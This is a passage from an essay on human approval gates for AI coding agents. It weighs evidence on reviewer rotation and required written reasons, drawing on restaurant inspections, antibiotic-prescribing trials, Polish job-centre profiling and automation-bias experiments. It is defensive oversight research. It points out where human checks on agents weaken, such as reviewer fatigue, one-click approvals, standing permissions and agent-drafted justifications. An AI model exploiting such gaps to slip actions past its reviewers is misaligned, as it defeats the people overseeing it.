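The best evidence that a different person finds more faults comes from studies of restaurants, factories and Chinese audits. The restaurant evidence is the strongest here because Jin and Lee ruled out capture, leaving attention as a likely cause. The bribery experiments show that rotation disrupts a corrupt relationship, but they do not test whether it helps catch faults that an honest official overlooks. Evidence from baggage screening supports limits on continuous work under heavy load, though Helton and Russell's experiment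 is more direct evidence that rest restores attention.

The signs that rotation does harm come mainly from cockpits, hospitals, and the first years of a new audit partner. These jobs all require a great deal of background to do well. Pilots and residents also carry out the work themselves, whereas a restaurant inspector only has to find fault with someone else's. With a checklist, she can do most of her job on her first day in an unfamiliar kitchen.

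A reviewer of AI actions can resemble either the inspector or the resident. Checking finished code against a security standard is much like the inspector's work. But a reviewer must know what happened in the first two steps of a database migration to decide whether the third is safe, so one who joins at that point is more like a resident who meets a patient halfway through treatment.

### An agent that is nearly always right

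An AI agent doesn't bribe its reviewer, so most of the benefit that Abbink measured has no counterpart at an approval gate. But two developers who regularly approve pull requests from each other's agents can trade quick approvals, and random assignment would make that trade harder to sustain, as it did with bribery in Bonn.

The restaurant result applies better to AI, and both of its explanations are plausible there. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions that a team builds up from earlier feedback. If the usual reviewer always complains about missing tests and never about security, the agent will start supplying tests, but the file will contain nothing about security. A reviewer with other concerns would notice what the first one never asked for. Rotation helps here even if the first reviewer is as attentive as ever and the agent isn't trying to game the review.

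The restaurant inspections also bear on whether reviewers who have become less attentive stay that way when they move to new work. The previous section's thin evidence suggested that they do. But an inspector who is new to a restaurant, and has probably inspected another kitchen the same week, reports more violations than a colleague who already knew the place. This suggests that a change of site is enough to restore some attention, without any time away from the work. If so, moving reviewers between agents may be more useful than Yu and colleagues' comparison of Copilot and Devin implied. However, restaurants differ visibly from one another, while switching between two coding agents that submit similar code to the same project may not feel like a change.

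This evidence is hard to apply to AI approvals mainly because agents' errors are rare. The factory auditors found more than six violations per visit, so they had constant reason to keep looking. A reviewer whose agent is right 99 times in 100 seldom finds anything wrong. A newcomer may start out alert, but after a few dozen harmless requests she has about as little reason to expect an error as the person she replaced.

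The benefit of a given improvement also depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a reviewer rejects 5 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Suppose also that a newcomer rejects 15% more of both, in line with the restaurant study. All of these assumptions except the 15% are invented. The lower row shows the case where only one request in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer's habits are the same.

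| Harmful requests | Requests per extra harmful one caught | Extra harmless ones rejected per catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 | about 1,300 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 13,000 | 40 |

Even in the lower row, rotation may be worthwhile if the harmful request would delete a hospital's records, but it almost certainly isn't for an agent that edits website text. The calculation understates the benefit of rotation if newcomers are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because they would then catch more harmful requests without rejecting more requests overall. None of the inspection studies can show whether newcomers are better at this, since they count reported violations and have no independent record of the violations that existed.

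The benefit of a fresh reviewer may also fade too quickly for rotation to be practical. In the Florida comparison, newcomers already had an advantage over inspectors on their second visit, so part of the benefit may be gone after one visit. For Anthropic's testers, the decline appeared within a session of about fifty prompts. If a developer gets a hundred prompts a day, an employer would have to replace her at midday every day to keep her within her first fifty, and would have to tell each replacement what the agent was doing and why. These handovers could easily cause more trouble than they prevent.

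Finished work is much better suited to reviewer rotation. A pull request, like a kitchen under inspection, stays in place long enough for a newcomer to examine it, and a software team usually has several people who could review it. It also arrives at a natural break between tasks, which avoids most of the danger of a handover. The Chinese audit results suggest that the team should also let the new reviewer recheck some of her predecessor's approvals, and tell the predecessor in advance that she will.

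## How could a required reason help, and which choice should need one?

A required reason doesn't need a second reviewer, so even a developer who works alone could adopt one. It might improve her decisions in four ways. Writing slows her down, it may prompt her to check the evidence, it shows her thinking to whoever reads it, and it leaves a record that someone can audit later. The first three could stop an error before the command runs, but an audit comes afterward.

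### What a reason adds to a click

If the developer whose agent wants to run `npm run migrate` has to type a reason before approving it, she has perhaps a minute to notice that a migration is not like the forty file edits she approved earlier. But the few lines in the approval box don't show which database the command will reach, so the extra time helps only if she uses it to open the configuration file and check.

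Whether a reviewer opens the file depends partly on what she has to write. If the box is marked "reason", she can write "looks fine" without looking anything up, or "Runs on the test copy, last backup at 9.10", which requires looking up two facts. If the box is marked "Which database will this change?", she can still guess, but her answer is a specific claim that a colleague or a simple script can check against the file.

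A reviewer has a motive to check if a colleague will read her reasons, since she won't want the colleague to find that she called a live database a test copy. She loses that motive if she learns that nobody opens the log, and she will probably work this out within weeks if nobody mentions what she has written.

A written reason can be useful later even if writing it didn't improve the decision. Suppose a reviewer approves a database migration that deletes live customer addresses. If she wrote "runs on the test copy", investigators can learn that she was wrong about the database and have its name added to the approval box. From her click alone, they would learn only that she approved. They should still read such reasons with some caution, because people may write what sounds acceptable and leave out what really persuaded them.

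An organisation can get some of these effects without requiring written reasons. It could slow reviewers down by locking the approval button for ten seconds, or have an expert discuss a few randomly chosen decisions with each reviewer every week, so that reviewers know someone may examine their reasoning. Written reasons are worth the extra effort mainly if they lead reviewers to check the evidence, which neither a locked button nor an occasional conversation does directly.

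### When does having to explain oneself help?

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they do not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done.

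In the model tested in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), people who know what their audience thinks can move towards its view with little effort. People who don't know its view and aren't already committed to a position try to anticipate objections, so they consider more sides of the question. People who are already committed put their effort into defending their position.

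An approval form can easily produce this last response. If the box for the reason opens only after the reviewer clicks "Approve", she has already chosen, and the easiest thing to write is a defence of her choice. Putting the box above the buttons should help a little, but she may still decide at a glance and then write a reason to fit.

A reviewer's earlier approvals can also commit her to a course of action. A developer who wrote on Monday that a new address table was sound will be reluctant to write on Tuesday that the migration built on it is a mistake. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list growing commitment to past investments among the ways accountability can backfire. A written reason may therefore commit her more strongly than a click would. A different reviewer on Tuesday would have no earlier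 approval to defend but would know less about Monday's step.

The reader's known preferences can distort the reason as well. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with professional staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what their audience would find acceptable over what was most accurate. The EDPS paper reports a similar effect in field experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre, where 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer writing for a manager who wants the feature by Friday will look for reasons to approve, while one writing for a security officer known for refusing things will look for reasons to reject and will turn down some harmless requests.

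It would be better to draw the person who reads the reasons at random from several experienced colleagues with different concerns. The reader needs to keep changing, because a reviewer who gets comments from one person for months will learn what that person likes. The reader also has to know enough to recognise a bad reason. Reviewers won't have much respect for a compliance officer who only checks that the box is filled in.

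The standard readers use to judge a reason also matters. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability, for how it turned out. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for process accountability. Outcomes depend partly on events nobody controls, and people who expect punishment for bad outcomes may follow the consensus for safety or keep defending a failed forecast. They add that a correct warning can look false if someone acts on it and prevents the harm. Similarly, when a reviewer rejects a destructive command at an approval gate, people see the delay but not the damage she prevented.

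Tetlock and Mellers quote standards for American intelligence analysts that would be easy to adapt for an approval form. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are and separate evidence from assumption. Reviewers could similarly be asked "What did you check yourself?" and "What are you taking from the agent's description?" In the migration example, an honest answer to the second question would show that the reviewer had only the agent's word that the database was a test copy.

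Tetlock and Mellers warn that process rules can become ritual, with people trying to look rigorous instead of trying to get the answer right. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also review research that favours judging people on process and note its limitations. A reviewer could learn to write "config checked, backup checked" without doing either. The organisation could guard against this by occasionally comparing the database she named with the one that changed, which would add a little outcome accountability.

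Even well-designed accountability may make reviewers more cautious without making them more discerning. Tetlock and Mellers mention studies in which it made people avoid risk rather indiscriminately. At an approval gate, that would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. These findings are also harder to apply to a permission prompt than to an official's decision or a code review, because someone who answers in two seconds has little time to anticipate objections.

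### Who writes the reason, and in what form?

A menu of reasons is the quickest option. The reviewer picks "tested", "low risk" or "within the task", and an auditor can later count how often reviewers gave each reason for a bad approval. But a menu also offers her reasons she did not have, and she can pick one without opening a file. A menu probably works better for rejections, because the agent can act on an entry such as "wrong database" or "outside the task".

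A free-text box makes the reviewer write her own reason, but that reason can still be empty. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a classroom trial in which many students who had to justify accepting flawed AI suggestions wrote something vague or repeated the AI's own argument. The best compromise may be a form with a menu for the type of reason and a box for one fact the reviewer has looked up.

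An official who assesses a person can write her view before seeing the machine's recommendation, so her reason cannot echo it. The drawback, going by the research on commitment, is that once she has written that a suspect is low risk, she may defend that view even if the machine has detected something she missed. The developer can't write first in quite this way, because she is judging the agent's proposal itself. But she could write down what the migration should do ("add one column, on the test copy") before she reads the script or the agent's account of it.

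Letting the agent draft the reason for approving its own action would defeat most of the purpose of requiring one. The reviewer would again only click to approve, and the log would contain a considered argument that she never made. That argument might mislead her as well as the auditor. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in algorithmic recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong.

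An AI system could help in other ways, such as comparing the reviewer's sentence with the configuration file and alerting her that the address belongs to the live database. It could also draft reasons only for rejections, so that rejecting takes no longer than approving.

### Which choice should take longer?

Many systems let reviewers approve an action with one click and require an explanation only if they reject it. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that this design encourages approval. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong that effect can be.

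Suppose a reviewer takes 2 seconds to approve an action and 60 to reject it, because she must write a reason for rejecting. Suppose also that approving a wrong action is as bad for her as losing another 600 seconds. If *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, approving is as bad for her, on average, as losing 2 + 600*p* seconds. Rejecting is better for her only if 600*p* is more than 58, which means a chance of error above about 9.7%.

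If one in 100 of the agent's requests is harmful, a reviewer who wanted only to save effort would reject a request only if it looked almost ten times as risky as the average. A real reviewer may well do better, because people also care about doing the job properly, but the form still pushes her towards approval on every request.

If only half of missed errors are traced to the reviewer, she expects to lose 300 seconds for each one instead of 600, and her threshold for rejecting rises to 19.3%. With the full 600 seconds, a menu that cuts the time for a rejection to 10 seconds would lower the threshold to 1.3%. Both figures count only her own lost time. If the migration would destroy a hospital's records, the harm to everyone else is far larger, and a threshold based on her time alone is much too high.

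So far the calculation has included only the time she takes to make a needless rejection. Under that assumption, the slightest doubt is enough to make her reject whenever approving and rejecting take equally long. In practice she would also have to sort out the delay caused by a needless rejection, so the right-hand column of the table adds 120 seconds for rejecting an action that was fine.

| Reason required for | She rejects if needless rejection is free | She rejects if it costs 120 seconds |
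|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | Above 9.7% | Above 24.7% |
| Neither, or both | At any chance of error | Above 16.7% |
| Approval only | Always | Above 8.6% |

In the right-hand column, requiring a reason for only one answer moves the threshold by about eight percentage points. The reviewer becomes more lenient if she must explain rejections and stricter if she must explain approvals. If both answers need a reason of the same length, the extra effort cancels out and she decides as she would without the rule, unless writing the reason changes her estimate of the risk.

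The requirement is meant to produce that change, which depends on whether she looks anything up. Suppose opening the configuration file takes 40 seconds and settles the question. When only rejections need a reason, opening the file and then answering takes her 42 + 58*p* seconds on average, where *p* is the chance of error. This is better for her than approving unread only if *p* is above 7.4%. When both answers need a reason but "looks fine" will do, the threshold drops only to 6.7%. For an ordinary request with a 1% chance of error, looking isn't worth her while in either case. But if she must give the database's name to approve, she has to either open the file or make something up.

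Organisations understandably prefer to require reasons only for rejections, because it takes much less time. If each reason takes a minute to write, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day and rejects three would spend about three minutes explaining the rejections. Explaining the approvals too would add about 97 minutes, which few employers or developers would accept. When approving and rejecting both take a minute, the most attractive option is one that stops the question from coming back, such as "Yes, and don't ask again". An organisation that requires reasons for single approvals should therefore require one for a standing permission too, or its reviewers will choose the standing permission and stop receiving prompts.

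For routine requests, it makes most sense to require no reason for either answer and to make a comment on a rejection optional. For serious requests, asking for a justification for both approvals and rejections, as Singapore suggests, avoids biasing the decision. Requiring a reason only for approval is defensible when the action is irreversible and a refusal does little harm, because the organisation then wants some extra caution.

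### Job seekers in Poland

Governments have used systems that took less effort to follow than to override. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, each with its own range of assistance. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, around 30% fell into the profile for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, for whom local offices in practice offered little. Clerks could change a person's profile, but according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded the change and the clerk was supposed to type a justification.

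Early statistics suggested that clerks overrode the software in just under one case in 100. This is consistent with the effort calculation, but the typed justification was only one of several obstacles. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS paper adds that they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

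A low override rate can also mean that people trust the machine. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS paper notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves. Trust is a less convincing explanation in Poland, where the government's own evaluation found that 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change.

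Clerks may also have disagreed in ways that the statistics missed. The profile depended partly on an interview. Clerks entered the answers, and for some questions they had to choose from a list. The question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work, for instance, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who thought someone belonged in a different profile could have picked a different answer and avoided both the override and the justification. AlgorithmWatch mentions decisions adjusted to suit the unemployed person but does not describe how clerks did this.

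### Judges in Kentucky

Kentucky judges receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and they must give a reason if they depart from its recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright on the results. The gap in incarceration rates between black and white defendants grew after the scores came into use, partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. The rest of the increase arose because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones.

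Having to give a reason evidently did not prevent this. The judges may have responded to facts that the score left out or treated similar facts differently according to race, and an auditor cannot tell which from a count of overrides. A written reason could in principle help, but only if it is specific to the case. A phrase like "flight risk" fits almost any defendant. The Kentucky result also shows the risk of relying on one average override rate, which would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

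### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, people who answer the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether a call needs investigation. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still close it without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. The requirement is a sign-off rather than a written reason, though the worker presumably has to tell the supervisor something.

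De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the decisions up to December 2017. A software fault had given some families the wrong score, often because information about their past had come through as zero. The researchers recalculated the scores, so they could see which flags were mistakes.

| System | Extra step for an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Typed justification | Just under 1% |
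| Allegheny, all flagged calls | Supervisor's approval | 34% |
| Allegheny, calls flagged by mistake | Supervisor's approval | 43% |

The Allegheny workers had to persuade another person before overriding the machine, yet they overrode it dozens of times as often as the Polish clerks. So an extra step doesn't by itself make overrides rare. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still find the correct information in the original call and the county's records, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The county's limited capacity probably contributed too. It investigated about 45% of calls before and after the tool arrived, apparently as many as its staff could handle, so workers may have closed some flagged cases to make room for others.

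The higher override rate for mistaken flags is encouraging, and it shows that workers used information other than the score. But it isn't evidence that the sign-off made them think harder. A family whose true score was lower would have looked less alarming to anyone who read the records, with or without a supervisor to convince.

The figures from before the tool don't isolate the effect of the sign-off either. Workers had investigated 58% of the calls that would have been flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71% of the calls that should have been flagged. Some of that increase may come from the trouble of asking a supervisor to approve closing a flagged call. But workers also began to investigate a smaller share of the calls with low and moderate scores, which they could close without approval, so the score alone evidently changed some decisions. The county never ran the tool without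 the sign-off, which would have shown how much the sign-off added.

A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* warns that both the public and officials tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. There is some evidence that the workers in Allegheny judged well. Among investigated calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, social workers later provided services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and in 15% of the others. This supports the decisions to investigate, but nobody did a similar check on the calls that workers closed.

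A Polish clerk had to justify any change to the machine's answer, whether or not it would help the job seeker. An Allegheny worker can order an investigation freely and needs approval only to close a case in which a child may be in danger. An investigation can do harm too, since it intrudes on a family that may have done nothing wrong, but the county evidently regards a missed case as worse. An approval gate would likewise work better if it required a reason for the choice whose mistakes would be worse, rather than for agreeing or disagreeing with the machine. A reviewer should have to give a reason to approve a migration of live customer records, but if an agent proposes to disconnect a server that is leaking those records, the reviewer should have to give a reason to leave it running.

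## Do people decide better when they must write a reason?

A trial of antibiotic prescribing provides the best evidence that having to write a reason changes what people do. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016) followed 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. They tested three measures against needless prescriptions and randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three.

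The first measure prompted clinicians who were prescribing an antibiotic to type a justification into the patient's electronic record. They could leave the box empty and still prescribe, but the record would show that they had given no justification. The second was a monthly email comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest needless antibiotics. The third suggested other treatments on the screen. Every clinician, including those in the control practices, first received some education on the prescribing guidelines.

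The researchers counted antibiotic prescriptions at nearly 17,000 visits for influenza, acute bronchitis and nonspecific respiratory infections such as colds. Guidelines do not support antibiotics for these illnesses, and the researchers excluded patients with other infections or chronic conditions that might have justified them, so almost every prescription counted was a mistake. The last column of the table shows how much more prescribing fell than in the control practices, adjusted for the other measures, with 95% confidence intervals.

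| Measure | Start of trial | Month 18 | Extra fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

An extra fall of 7.0 points means the prompt prevented about one needless prescription for every 14 such visits. Hedt and Gersema, in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, a University of Southern California news article, reported reductions of 16 to 18 points compared with the control group. Those figures overstate the effect because they are the whole fall in each group, and prescribing in the control practices fell by 11 points without any of the three measures. The education may have caused that fall, or doctors may have been more careful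 because they knew they were in a study.

The monthly email did nearly as well as the written justification, and it didn't interrupt anyone's work. The two intervals overlap so much that the trial can't show which measure was better.

An earlier pilot of the same measures found no benefit from the prompt. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, needless prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions did not do significantly better than the rest. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports an odds ratio of 0.98 for the pilot, where 1 would mean no effect, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. A fall from 13.1% to 6.1%, roughly the effect in the main trial, is an odds ratio of about 0.43, which is just inside that interval,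 so the pilot was too small to contradict the main trial. Prescribing may also have fallen so far across the whole group that the prompt had little left to prevent.

Doctors could have avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, much as Polish clerks could have changed a job seeker's profile by picking a different answer. The pilot's results are somewhat reassuring. If doctors had only relabelled bronchitis as something that warrants antibiotics, prescribing for all respiratory infections combined would have stayed about the same, but it fell from 38.7% to 24.2%.

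### After the prompts stopped

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) examined the same practices for 12 months after the measures ended. The table uses the rates in Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017), which start slightly higher than the trial's final rates.

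| Measure during the trial | When it ended | 12 months later | Gap to controls, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1, then 1.6 points |
| Comparison with colleagues | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4, then 5.5 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8, then 3.0 points |

A year after the prompt disappeared, the doctors who had written justifications no longer differed significantly from the controls, but those who had received the emails still prescribed less. According to Hedt and Gersema, the researchers thought the emails might have worked for longer because they did not depend on prompts in the electronic record. Doctors may also have come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity.

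The relapse makes it more likely that the prompt itself caused the improvement. If the doctors had improved only because of the education or a general trend, they should not have got worse when the box was removed. The relapse also suggests that 18 months of justifying prescriptions did not create a lasting habit. An organisation can keep the box at an approval gate indefinitely, so this is a problem only if it hopes to train reviewers with a few months of written reasons and then return to one-click approval.

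The doctors apparently kept responding to the prompt throughout the trial, since their prescribing was still far below the controls' in month 18. But they can't have seen it often, because the study's visits average about 68 per clinician over 18 months, or roughly four a month, and the prompt was relevant only when the doctor wanted to prescribe. A developer who answers a hundred approval prompts a day sees more than that on the first day. The trial is therefore weak evidence that requiring a reason would stay effective when prompts are that frequent.

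### What doctors write

Asking for a reason can change decisions even if the reasons people type are poor, because some people will drop the order instead of explaining it. But poor reasons are of little use to a colleague or auditor who reads them later.

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown, Zelch and colleagues, 2022) examines 560 reasons that 50 clinicians wrote in 2019 at three primary care clinics of a Chicago health system. The clinics were piloting prompts for opioid painkillers, risky medication in older adults, and tests that older adults often don't need, such as prostate cancer screening in men aged 76 or over. Each prompt first encouraged the clinician to cancel the order. Clinicians who went ahead saw a box to enter a reason, which other clinicians could read. If they left it blank, a standard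 sentence in the record noted the missing justification.

The study did not measure whether the prompts changed what doctors ordered. Brown and colleagues think a prompt may be unlikely to change a doctor's mind about the current patient but could influence how she treats later ones. They expect a smaller effect than the antibiotic trial would suggest.

Doctors entered a reason at 64% of the visits where a prompt appeared and left the standard sentence in place at the rest. Three physicians on the research team then rated whether each reason showed that the order was clinically appropriate.

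| Type of order | Prompts answered with a reason | Appropriate | Uncertain | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 76% | 21% | 76% | 2% |
| Risky medication in older adults | 42% | 35% | 60% | 6% |
| Tests in older adults | 21% | 61% | 5% | 34% |

Across all three types, the raters judged 65% of the reasons uncertain and 29% appropriate. Because doctors often wrote nothing, fewer than one visit in five had a reason that was enough by itself to show the order was sound. Even specialists found the reasons hard to judge, and the three raters had to discuss 70% of them before agreeing on a category.

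The reasons averaged 29 characters, about the length of "runs on test copy, backed up". Most named a diagnosis or symptom, gave background (for instance, that other treatments had failed), or noted a conversation with the patient. Some doctors wrote only "discussed", and others wrote a version of "benefits outweigh risk", which would fit almost any order. One wrote that they were covering for a colleague.

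A decision rated uncertain may still have been right. The raters saw only the text in the box, and a doctor who typed "kidney stone" may have had good grounds for an opioid elsewhere in the record. Doctors also write for colleagues who can open the full record, so they may see no need to repeat it. Similarly, a reviewer of AI actions could have checked everything and typed only a few words.

The raters reached a verdict on nearly all the reasons for tests but on only about a quarter of those for opioids, probably because the question about tests was narrower. A prostate cancer test in an older man is reasonable if he has certain symptoms or a worrying earlier result, and a doctor can state either in a few words. Choosing an opioid depends on much more. "Which database will this change?" resembles the question about tests, while "Why are you approving this?" resembles the one about opioids.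 The comparison between tests and opioids is rough, because doctors answered only about a fifth of the prompts for tests, and those who answered may have been the ones with something definite to write.

About a third of the reasons doctors gave for ordering tests were inappropriate. One doctor wrote that a surgeon had asked for the test before an operation, and another that the patient insisted. These statements explain why the doctors ordered the tests without giving a medical reason for them. Similarly, a reviewer who writes that the agent needs the migration to finish its task explains the approval without showing that the migration is appropriate.

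Short reasons take little time to type, but a reviewer who spends only those few seconds on a reason has no time to look anything up. At an ordinary typing speed of about 200 characters a minute, 29 characters take about nine seconds, so a developer who approved 100 requests a day would spend about 15 minutes typing reasons.

Designers can also use the reasons to find unnecessary prompts. Brown and colleagues suggest that if doctors keep giving the same valid diagnosis, the software could stop asking when that diagnosis is on file. Similarly, if a software team's reviewers kept typing "test copy" and were right each time, the approval software could check the database's address and ask for a reason only when the address belongs to the live records. A few weeks of written reasons might be enough to identify such cases.

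### Answering for work done with a machine

The doctors explained their own choices, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate explains why she accepted a machine's proposal. Experiments with automated aids, mostly in simulated aircraft, are closer to the reviewer's situation.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how such experiments measure automation bias. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they followed a target, watched gauges and reported their position. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none. The aid also failed to announce six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared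 with 0.18 for students without it.

Excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students who used it underestimated its accuracy. They estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. Despite their doubts, they did not look at the gauges, which were on the same screen. Requiring a reason might prevent such lapses if students had to read a gauge to write one. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

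Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability would reduce both kinds of error. It did when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but other kinds of accountability did not help. This makes sense, because checking a gauge improves accuracy, but someone who has to answer for her speed, for example, would have less reason to stop and check. An employer that requires reasons for approvals but also questions reviewers about slow responses could easily cancel out the benefit.

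A second experiment also had a favourable result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountability might have less effect on people who approve the actions of a coding agent that is right 99 times in 100, because checking its work would seldom reveal an error.

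Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this only when they re-examined the data. Feeling accountable may have led those pilots to check more, or careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

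Pilots already answer for their flying, so being held accountable by a researcher may have added little. If so, accountability would help most for people who had none before. A security officer whose job is to approve dangerous changes is probably like the pilots, while a developer clicking through prompts on her own machine is more like the students.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, looked for earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation and found only two. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that they would have an interview about their choices, and the other half that he was not collecting data. The first group shared significantly more. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe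 the same experiment, reports that this group also took more time.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people who believe nobody is recording their results may try less hard than usual. People who share more with a machine also don't necessarily notice more of its mistakes. The extra time is the most relevant finding, because it suggests that people slowed down when they expected to explain themselves, even with no supervisor in the room. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long such effects last, because most of the experiments were short.

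In settings without automation, what people are accountable for also affects how well they do. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their reasoning, their results, both or neither. Those who were accountable made better forecasts, and answering for results improved accuracy more than answering for reasoning did, by a margin that grew over time. But answering for reasoning led people to share knowledge in a way that made observers more accurate.

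This qualifies Tetlock and Mellers's case for judging people on their process. A written reason is a form of process accountability, so it may help the colleagues who read it more than the reviewer who writes it. The reviewer might improve more if someone later told her which of her approvals turned out badly. Forecasters in a tournament routinely learn their results, but a reviewer may never find out that a harmless-looking change exposed customer data.

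### Stricter or more discerning?

Little direct evidence exists on people who must justify accepting an AI's advice, apart from Tao and colleagues' classroom trial, in which many reasons were empty. Research on other ways of helping people use AI advice gives some idea of how often such measures succeed.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Measures meant to help people do this worked in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so results may be better among people who know their subject. Even so, an organisation should not assume that adding a step to its approval form will help.

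A measure can change how often people reject advice without making them better at choosing what to reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. With one presentation, participants rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the correct advice. With another, they rejected 35.4% and 22.6%. The researchers found no detectable change in how often people corrected the AI's errors, and richer displays did not help them tell good advice from bad. Overall, people rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those.

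A required reason for approvals might likewise make reviewers stricter without making them better at telling good actions from bad ones. The antibiotic trial cannot rule this out, because Meeker and colleagues measured prescriptions for illnesses that hardly ever call for an antibiotic. Their main result therefore doesn't show whether doctors also withheld antibiotics from patients who needed them.

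### From prescriptions to approvals

In the trial, doctors had to give a reason only for prescriptions that the guidelines discouraged. Dropping the prescription was therefore both the easier choice and the right one. The figures improved whether a doctor reconsidered or just didn't feel like typing a reason. This was good for patients either way, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

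At most approval gates, reviewers are expected to say yes, and yes is usually correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its reviewer would approve them all if approval took one click. Suppose also that when she has to write a reason for each approval, she gives up on 7% of the requests and rejects them. The 7% is only illustrative, chosen to match the seven-point difference in the antibiotic trial. The table shows what she would reject if she gave up at random, and if she were ten times as likely to give up on a harmful request as on a harmless one.

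| How she gives up | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7 of 10 | 69 of 990 |
| Ten times as often on harmful requests | 6.4 of 10 | 64 of 990 |

She rejects 70 requests in both cases. The requirement is almost useless in the first case. In the second, it catches most of the harmful requests but also causes many needless delays. In the antibiotic trial, nearly all the prescriptions that doctors dropped were mistakes, regardless of why they dropped them.

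Requiring a reason for rejections as well as approvals, as Singapore's framework suggests, would stop reviewers from rejecting requests merely to avoid typing. But it would also remove whatever part of the antibiotic trial's effect came from doctors who wanted to avoid typing. Nobody has measured how large that part was, so requiring reasons for both decisions might achieve much less than the trial did.

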